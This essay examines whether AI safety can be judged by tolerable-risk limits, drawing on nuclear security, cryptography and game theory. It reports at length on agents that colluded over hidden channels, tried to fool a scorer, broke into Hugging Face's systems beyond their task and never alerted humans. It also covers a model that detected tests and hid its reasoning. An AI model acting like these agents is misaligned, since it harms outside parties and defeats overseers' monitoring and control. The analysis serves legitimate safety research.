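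Brown and Cox's most useful example concerns an attacker who does research. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut B's toll to 100,000, or spread her budget and cut the toll of each plan to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one plan. The best defence depends on what he can find out first, as their figures imply:

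| What the attacker can learn before he attacks | Expected deaths if she defends only against B | Expected deaths if she splits her budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work (he prefers A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Ordinary risk assessment gives the right answer in the first row and the wrong one in the other two. When the defender can't tell which row she is in, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Here this means splitting the budget, which results in 60,000 more deaths if the attacker knows nothing and 198,000 fewer if he knows everything. She could instead ask intelligence analysts to guess what he knows, but in a later rejoinder Brown and Cox warn that this may be worse than useless if he knows things the analysts don't.

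They don't conclude that defence against an intelligent attacker is hopeless. An attacker, unlike a pump, can sometimes be deterred. An attacker who can check both plans will find 28% of the time that neither works, and call off the attack.

### How other fields judge whether a defence is good enough

Engineers defending the reply can point out that banks and airports stay open despite intelligent enemies such as thieves and hijackers. Whether this helps the reply depends on how banks and airports decide that they are safe enough.

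In *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, Shlegeris compares several fields as models for AI. He says safety engineering probably has the most methodical approach to arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail unacceptably. But he thinks it is a poor match for AI because it deals mainly with unexpected interactions between the parts of a complex system and "mostly isn't adversarial".

| Field | The opponent it plans for | How its practitioners judge a defence, according to Shlegeris |
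|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Mostly none | Structured safety cases and close study of past disasters |
| Insider-threat prevention | A few employees who abuse their access | Checklists, common sense and some mock attacks |
| Computer security | Outsiders who exploit unexpected interactions between parts | Mainly mock attacks |
| Physical security at nuclear plants | A trained, armed group with inside help | Checklists and mock assaults |
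| Adversarial risk analysis | An attacker who makes the best response to the defender's plan | Calculations from game theory |

The table shows a problem for the engineering reply. The field with the best methods for showing that failure is rare mostly assumes that nobody is trying to cause it, and most fields that do assume an opponent have no comparable way to quantify their safety. Shlegeris considers insider threats the closest match, but a company can have one employee check another's work because most employees aren't spies. Copies of one AI model might all be untrustworthy at once, which would be an extreme common-cause failure.

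Nuclear regulators have no figure for how likely an assault is, so they specify the attacker that a plant must withstand. Engineers call this specification a design-basis threat. The American rule that Shlegeris quotes requires a plant to withstand a cyberattack and an assault by a determined group with military training. The group includes people willing to die and has handheld automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and someone on the inside. Inspectors first talk through attack scenarios using a model of the site, then send a mock assault force to try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the core. Shlegeris believes that the exact size of the force is secret.

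Adversarial risk analysis, which uses game theory to plan practical security, comes closest to giving a number. Suppose an airport has ten entrances and three patrols. If the patrols follow a fixed rota, an attacker can study it for a week and then use an unguarded entrance. If staff instead choose three entrances at random each hour, he has a 30% chance of meeting a patrol at any entrance, even if he has read the whole plan, as long as he can't see the latest choice. Los Angeles airport apparently uses a method like this. Shlegeris thinks adversarial risk analysis works best for problems that defenders understand well, and says developers know less about an AI opponent's abilities and strategies. He doesn't know of anyone who has used it to argue that they had met a safety obligation.

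Cryptographers go further by putting an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success and stating the assumptions behind it. A common type of secret key is a string of 128 random bits, which has about 340 billion billion billion billion possible values. An attacker who tried a trillion keys every second for a billion years would have about one chance in 11 billion of finding the right one. This limit holds even if the attacker is far cleverer than the cryptographer and knows everything about the design except the key, as long as guessing is the best method available. For many schemes, cryptographers support that assumption by proving that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve.

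Encryption is the best answer to the idea that a clever enough opponent always finds a way, because guessing the key can be impractical for any opponent. But the proof covers only the attack it describes, and someone who steals the key doesn't have to guess it. Shlegeris is doubtful about applying theoretical computer security to AI because in this setting "we don't have mathematical guarantees about almost anything". Nobody has proved that a model would have to solve a problem as hard as guessing a key to cause a catastrophe.

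Each of these defences also relies on an assumed limit on the opponent. The nuclear rule covers only attackers with certain weapons, the airport assumes that attackers can't see the latest patrol list, and the cryptographer assumes that attackers have limited computing power. A developer who borrows any of these methods has to assume the same kind of limit on an AI system and give reasons for believing that it holds.

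### Whether training creates an opponent

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that training need not create an adversary. On this view, the comparison with computer security is misleading because thieves exist whether or not a bank builds a website, while an AI system that attacks its own safeguards exists only if developers make one. If they don't, the ordinary failure rate might be a fair guide, because the system would meet the one bad situation in a million only by chance.

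The usual reply is that something can exploit gaps without being hostile, as bacteria do when they evolve resistance to an antibiotic. The drug kills the susceptible bacteria, the resistant ones multiply, and eventually a treatment that once cured nearly everyone stops working for most patients.

Training can do the same to a safeguard. Suppose a model cheats 1,000 times during training. It cheats 990 times in a way that an automatic checker always catches and ten times in a way that the checker always misses, so the checker catches 99% of the cheating. Training then penalises the cheating that was caught and rewards the rest, until only the second kind remains. The checker now catches none of the cheating, although nobody has changed the checker and the model did not intend to defeat it.

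Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, argues in lectures published as Christiano and Wiblin that something like this is happening. He says current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

Pope's objection is still partly right. A system that cheats for a high score looks for weaknesses in whatever stands between it and that score. Unlike a true enemy, which would look everywhere, it has no reason to look for a weakness in the power switch unless somebody is about to use the switch before it finishes. Developers can also reduce the incentive to cheat, for example by not rewarding cheating and not setting tasks that can be passed only by cheating. But they have to know where the cheating is, and in the example above they relied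 on the checker to tell them.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI systems searching for weaknesses on a large scale. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they found in six days at OpenAI while working for METR.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data from a program by exploiting one particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which means many agents had a task that no one could complete honestly.

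OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task in the test. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got their answers and fail them for cheating.

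OpenAI hadn't included that check. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by handing in the answers, but instead spent days trying to defeat the nonexistent check. The agents resemble Brown and Cox's attacker, who reads the assessment and plans around it, except that the agents had misread it.

The attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part, grew out of this effort. On 10 July one agent found working login details for the company's site, and over the next two days agents got deep into its systems. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

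Many people had believed the agents were after the answers, a view that also appeared in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer. The investigators examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more generally, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives. The counts are rough because an AI model did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it closely.

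Several of the findings support Pope's side. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, although the agents often planned around automatic security checks. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the other agents whether it should email a researcher to request access to some data, and seems to have dropped the idea when a third agent objected on ethical grounds.

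But these scruples rarely changed what the agents did. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 records, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent alerted one.

The evidence therefore supports the reply to Pope more than it supports Pope. The agents searched for weaknesses because the search seemed to lead to a better score. Nobody has shown that they were hostile to people, but an engineer working out whether a safeguard will hold is concerned with the search, whatever the motive.

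### Searches that shared their results

The agents also broke two assumptions in the arithmetic of searching. One is that the tries are independent. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a certain weakness. On average about one of them finds it, and the other 1,199 get nowhere. If they can talk, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds it, and then all 1,200 have it:

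1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,200 ≈ 0.70

Something like this happened on 11 July. One agent found a way further into Hugging Face, another confirmed it and posted the result, and hundreds dropped other projects to use it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results only the others could use. In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considers this the most worrying part (Clark, 2026). He fears that AI systems are both better than people at coordinating and much faster. But the investigators also found that agents overwrote one another's work, and that one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. In the period studied, the group never achieved its main aim, a general way to fool the scorer.

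The other assumption is that detection ends the search. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the attack as undetected, but there had been a warning on 4 July, when earlier agents overloaded an internal OpenAI system and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and replaced the system, erasing the messages agents had left there. It approved a restart on 7 July. By the following evening, agents that had never seen the old messages had found new ways to leave messages.

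In the example with a 1% chance of detection, this would count as a success for the detector, because somebody noticed and the search stopped. But the company removed the results of one search and left in place most of what had caused it, including the impossible tasks and a shared system that agents could use to communicate, and a new set of agents then started again.

### What remains in dispute

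People who accept the same facts disagree about how close the agents came to a real attempt to take control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She thinks that, compared with the cheating developers knew about six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She says the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but could easily have done so if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

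According to the essay in the Breakthrough Journal, there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It says they used tactics learned in training, where undetected cheating had earned rewards. That explanation describes optimisation finding gaps without hostile intent, so it is a better argument against claims of machine malice than against worry about safeguards.

A reader of Cotra's post similarly suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, and that the agents may just have been trying very hard to finish a task where messages, concealment and influence over the scorer were useful.

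Nobody outside OpenAI has established where the behaviour came from, and the investigation did not cover how it arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that explains much of what happened, developers may be able to prevent a repeat fairly easily.

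It is also unclear how the incident ended. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a lasting presence inside OpenAI after 12 July. This is a weak claim, since the evidence is also consistent with their not having done so. But the investigators could not rule out a lasting presence, because OpenAI had limited them to events up to 13 July, and the company reports that agents compromised more of its infrastructure after that date.

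Some of the doubt concerns the investigation itself. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They admit they might not have noticed if it had misled them. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

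The investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which is the most important gap for the engineering reply. Another of Cotra's readers asked why the company hadn't run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. The incident doesn't settle whether basic precautions like these would have prevented the attack. If they would have, the attack mainly shows that OpenAI didn't take them, and an engineer can fix that. The problem is much more serious if the agents would have got past good precautions too.

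### What an engineer could still claim

If a system can search intelligently for weaknesses, a failure rate from ordinary use isn't enough to show that it is safe. An engineer could claim, in the form nuclear regulators use, that a system with certain abilities, access and time can't get past the safeguards, or that people will stop it before it does. This is still a claim about tolerable risk, so the engineering reply still works in this form, although it requires much more than the version about pumps.

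Testing the claim requires a mock attacker at least as good as the real one. Nuclear inspectors can find one because their mock assault force and the attackers described in the rule both consist of trained people. If an AI system is weaker than the best human experts, those experts can play the attacker. For a stronger system, the obvious stand-in is a copy of the system, which might recognise the test and hold back. For a superintelligence, nobody could write down the attacker's abilities in advance, so there would be no design-basis threat to test against. Yampolskiy's position is strongest here, and this argument for it doesn't depend on any theorem.

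She also has to show that detection leads to a shutdown lasting until somebody has removed the cause. After one crash, aviation authorities sometimes ground a whole type of aircraft until they understand what went wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents were running again three days after the outage.

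## What risk would be tolerable, and what developers have shown

Anyone who claims that safeguards will hold against an AI system that searches for their weak points still has to say what failure rate would be tolerable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety announces before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe. Almost everybody would call that risk too high, but it is much harder to say what risk would be low enough.

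### How limits fall as the harm grows

Regulators usually require worse accidents to be less likely. The International Civil Aviation Organization applies this rule by sorting hazards into five levels of likelihood and five of severity. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same approach for AI, where the possible harms range from a few dozen deaths to people losing all control over their future.

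It isn't obvious how fast the limit should fall. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, use an illustrative limit of one in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Extinction would kill about eight billion, or eight million times as many. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = 1/80,000,000,000,000

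That is one extinction in 80 trillion years, nearly 6,000 times the age of the universe. No conceivable evidence could show that an AI system met that limit, and the limit doesn't even count the people who would never be born. Anyone who wants a usable limit for extinction therefore has to choose a looser one and defend the choice.

Some of the usual reasons for tolerating risk also don't apply to extinction. A chemical company that poisons a river can compensate the people who live beside it, but after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate or to learn from what happened. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that the head of an AI company had privately said to him that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate. Such regulation could help prevent extinction only if a survivable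 disaster came first.

The people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to it either. Someone who thinks flying is too dangerous can take the train, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction. Fortune (2026) reports Russell's complaint that technology companies are gambling with the future of the human species. If every person had to consent, a single objector could stop any reactor or motorway, so societies usually let governments accept such risks on their citizens' behalf. That works less well for AI, because a government that accepted a risk of extinction would also be accepting it for the citizens of every other country. This is a good argument for a strict limit on the risk, set internationally, but it doesn't show that the limit must be zero.

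### Limits proposed for AI

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell derives his own limit from nuclear power. He supposes that people accept one meltdown in 10 million years, and infers that an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, presumably per year.

Russell's starting point is much stricter than the NRC's goal for core damage, which is one in 10,000 per year. Reducing the NRC's figure by the same factor of 10 to 100 would give a limit for extinction of between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. Russell also says that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. This implies a risk of about one in 1,000 per year, roughly equal to a 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century.

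Craig Kaplan, who designs AI systems, has a looser target. He told the podcaster Shapira that he wants to reduce the chance of doom to 0.01% by building networks of AI systems that check one another. If doom means extinction, a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

| Who gives the figure | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, as an example | A catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths | 1 in 1,000 for each period of use |
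| Buhl and colleagues, as an illustration | An event that kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 10 million per year |
| Kaplan | Doom | 1 in 10,000 in total |
| Russell | Extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year |

The first two limits concern harms of similar size, but they differ by a factor of 10,000 if a period of use lasts a year. Neither group derived its figure from anything, and neither presents it as a recommendation.

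Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies start defining such limits but not use them to settle decisions yet, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They suggest using risk limits mainly to decide which abilities in a model should trigger stronger safeguards. Testers can measure what a model can do much more easily than how likely it is to cause a disaster.

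For example, a regulator might decide that a model may add no more than one in 10,000 per year to the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts guess that ten groups a year will attempt one, and that each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. With a model that can guide them through every step, they would each have a one-in-10,000 chance. The model then adds:

10 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) = 9/10,000

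This is nine times the limit. The company can therefore require safeguards once a model is able to guide someone through every step, and those safeguards must deny this help to at least eight groups in nine. It can test both the model's ability and the safeguards, although the calculation behind these thresholds relies on many guesses.

Koessler and colleagues think a limit fixed in advance would stop a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But the company would then have a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors, who might each judge one stage of a biological attack: forming the idea, obtaining the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. No single assessor could then adjust the total to fit the limit. Small biases would still multiply, however. If all five assessors guessed half the true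 value, the combined estimate would be 32 times too low.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set a limit. The European Union has gone only part of the way. Its European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* belongs to a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs has to do the following:

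1. Define levels of risk for each serious danger, mainly in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached.
2. Explain how these levels keep the risk acceptable.
3. Add a safety margin for mistakes in testing, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that somebody or something gets around.
4. Go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and otherwise hold back, restrict or withdraw the model while it improves the safeguards.

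The company must also send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and say under what conditions it would no longer hold. The code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they have to decide beforehand. That is better than deciding afterwards, but it leaves the decision with companies that have an interest in meeting the limit they set.

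### What people in the field estimate

The best-known estimates of catastrophe are far above any of these limits, but they measure different things under different conditions.

| Who | Estimate | Event | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity | None given |
| Elon Musk, who owns an AI company | 20% | The same | None given |
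| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | 10% | The same | None given |
| Kaplan | 10% or more | Doom | Developers keep to current AI with guardrails |
| Paul Christiano | About 50% | AI systems take over | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| Christiano | 1 in 3 | Developers build a superintelligence that could overthrow the government | Within a year, with no slowdown |

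Christiano's estimates are the most carefully described. In the November 2026 lectures published as Christiano and Wiblin, he defines a takeover as AI systems making the important decisions while people are no more able to stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but a takeover in this sense need not mean extinction. He hopes the true chance of a takeover is well below 50%, because people won't develop AI in the fastest way possible. Even with realistic policies, he calls the risk "exceptionally high", but he doesn't give a second number.

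His one-in-three estimate, from a podcast interview, concerns what developers will be able to build, not whether such a system would try to overthrow anyone. In the lectures he says there is a high risk of a takeover within three years. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees material risk within six to 18 months.

Christiano says that any number is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past events to calculate it from. Kaplan also told Shapira that nobody knows the true probability, and called his own survey data bad. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such estimates therefore applies to all of these.

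The estimates are a problem for the engineering reply even if they are far too high. If Christiano's 50% estimate were 100 times too high, the chance of a takeover would be 0.5%. Spread over 50 years, that is about one in 10,000 per year, still ten times the loosest limit on extinction risk that follows from the NRC's goal. Someone who regards a takeover as less bad than extinction might accept a looser limit, but probably not a much looser one if the takeover was permanent.

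Defenders of the reply can answer that these estimates describe what might happen if development continues on roughly its current course, whereas a limit applies to a particular system and its safeguards. If AI as a whole has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, a model that summarises letters need not have the same chance, but a frontier developer does have to explain why its own share of the risk is so small.

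### How risk adds up over time

An annual limit that sounds strict may allow a lot of risk in the long run. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a thousand years is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The total risk also depends on the number of developers. The EU code's drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. If ten companies each ran a one-in-1,000 risk every year, the limit in Clymer and colleagues' example, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years would be about 39%. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), but now allow 100 in a million for all three together. An AI regulator could similarly set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies.

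Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine could avoid this accumulation only if its risk kept falling, like the error rate of the gate that screened a system's changes to itself. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, works out the chance that something survives for ever if its yearly risk keeps shrinking. If it survives the first year with probability *p*, and the risk in each later year is about *b* times the risk in the year before, the chance that it survives for ever is:

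*p*^(1/(1 − *b*))

If the risk starts at 1% and roughly halves every year, as in the example of the gate, *p* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.5. The chance of surviving for ever is 0.99², or about 98%, so the total risk is again about 2%. Eubanks calls the exponent the "years at risk". It is two here because facing the shrinking risk for ever is about as dangerous as facing the first year's risk twice.

So people could have a good chance of lasting safety without a guarantee, but only if the risk keeps falling. If it halved each year until it reached one in 10,000 and then stayed there, the total risk over a thousand years would be about 11%. Eubanks makes a similar point about backups. Someone who adds a copy of a file every year can preserve it indefinitely if the copies fail independently, but not if there is a constant chance that a comet destroys them all.

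The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it were 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, catastrophe would still be certain in the end. But the cumulative chance of catastrophe would take about 10^30 years to reach 50%, long after the last stars had burned out. For practical purposes, it may be enough for the risk to start low and fall slowly.

Nobody knows whether AI risk will fall. A developer who relies on it falling has to show that safety is improving faster than the danger grows, which Cappelen and colleagues doubt.

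### Whether the danger of delay justifies more risk

Most limits assume that doing nothing is safe. An airline that finds a cracked wing can leave the aircraft on the ground, where it harms nobody. Christiano doubts that the assumption holds for AI. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi (2026) reports Christiano's fear that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety reasons, the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. According to BetaKit, Christiano also sees risks for people who don't use AI when other companies and countries do.

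If delay is dangerous, it makes sense to compare the total risk of each option. Imagine that releasing a system now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Waiting a year carries a 3% chance that somebody steals it and causes a catastrophe, but otherwise gives the developer time to cut the risk to 5%. The total risk of waiting is:

3% + 97% × 5% ≈ 8%

Waiting is better, but if a year's work would reduce the risk only to 9%, the total risk would be nearly 12%, and releasing the system now would be safer.

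Delay could also lead to deaths by postponing medical advances. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million deaths. But if the delay reduced the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save, on average, eight million people who are alive now. Supporters of faster development therefore need to believe either that AI's benefits would be enormous and quick, or that a year of safety work would achieve very little.

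Christiano himself draws the opposite conclusion from the danger of delay. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, while their systems are less dangerous, and use the time to improve security so that they can stop later without losing a powerful system to thieves. In the example, better security might cut the 3% to 1% and make waiting even safer.

Competition makes the argument from delay more suspicious. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) observes that whenever one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Each company can then point to the danger from the others, though all of them are helping to create it.

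A risk can be smaller than the alternative and still be intolerable. A passenger on a burning ship may be right to jump into freezing water, but that danger would be unacceptable on an ordinary voyage. Similarly, an emergency might justify a government in accepting a 5% risk, but that wouldn't show that the engineering reply had succeeded, because the reply is that AI's risk can be made comparable to the risks people accept from other technologies.

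### Safety cases on paper

In 2024, researchers began to work out what a safety case for frontier AI would contain. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument and expect developers to need them roughly in this order as systems become more capable:

- The system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even without restrictions.
- It could cause one if it were free to, but control measures would stop it.
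- It could get past the controls, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge it safe.

They rate 16 examples of such arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. The first two kinds depend on finding testers who are about as good as the system and its users at thinking of ways to cause harm. The third will probably need fundamental research advances, because a system might behave well only until it detects a good opportunity to misbehave.

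Buhl and colleagues sketch a case of the first kind, for a model that anyone with a free account could use. The developer would argue that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities. The evidence would include tests of those abilities, attempts by outsiders to misuse the model, and forecasts of how much users might improve it over the following year. If the model improved more than forecast, the developer would have to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues say that a case like this might not be good enough even for near-term systems, and that the methods are at an early stage.

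Feakins and colleagues had both proposals in mind when they complained in March 2026 that AI researchers mostly defend finished models. They warn that a safety case that leaves out earlier design decisions may become "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision already made. They also object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that outsiders should write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. The British defence ministry considered and rejected such documents, and their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

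The last objection is weaker than the first. An AI company that writes its own safety case has strong reasons to overlook dangers, whatever the ministry decided about military equipment, and somebody should have the job of finding them.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has a different worry. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence of risk throughout development.

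Both sides could be right if companies produced good cases, but there are reasons to doubt they will. If the available evidence leaves a 3% chance that a powerful system is plotting against its developers, and the limit is 0.25%, control measures would have to stop at least 11 attempts in 12. The company would also have to protect the system from foreign governments' best hackers. A company that couldn't show these things might have to wait years while its rivals continued. If it considered itself more careful than its rivals, it could persuade itself that stopping would make the world less safe.

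### What developers have done

The release of OpenAI's model Astra in September 2026 shows how hard it is to get evidence of safety. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI first paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, an expensive precaution. But testers found that about half the time Astra could detect that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

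How much it matters that Astra recognised half the tests depends on which ones it recognised. If they were a random half, excluding them would only double the upper limit on the failure rate given by the rule of three. But Astra might have recognised mainly the tests of dangerous behaviour, and the remaining tests would then provide little evidence about the failures that matter most. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI treated this uncertainty as a reason for caution but not for withholding the model.

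Anthropic has promised regular risk reports instead of firm limits. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models, calls for a report on threats, evidence and safeguards every three to six months. The company says it will work towards having outsiders review the reports in public. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the reports among the most important parts of the policy, but sees the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time.

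These reports are supposed to be candid about both the total risk from a model and the risk it adds to what rivals' models already pose. The distinction matters when setting a limit on risk. If five factories each discharge enough poison to kill every fish in a river, closing only one would save no fish. All five could therefore stay open under a limit on added risk, but not under a limit on total risk.

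An aircraft manufacturer has to compare an estimated probability with a limit set by somebody else. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies didn't appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a limit but doesn't estimate how likely the imaginary model is to exceed it. The executives' estimates give a probability without a limit. The EU code allows companies to use risk estimates to define their levels but doesn't require it, and a company can send its justification to the AI Office without publishing it.

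Even a published comparison would need careful reading. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and a regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake. If the true risk in that case is 10%, the regulator should put the overall risk at about:

1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

The calculated risk of one in a million hardly affects the total. To bring the total down to about one in 100,000, the developer would have to make the regulator 99.99% sure that the argument was sound.
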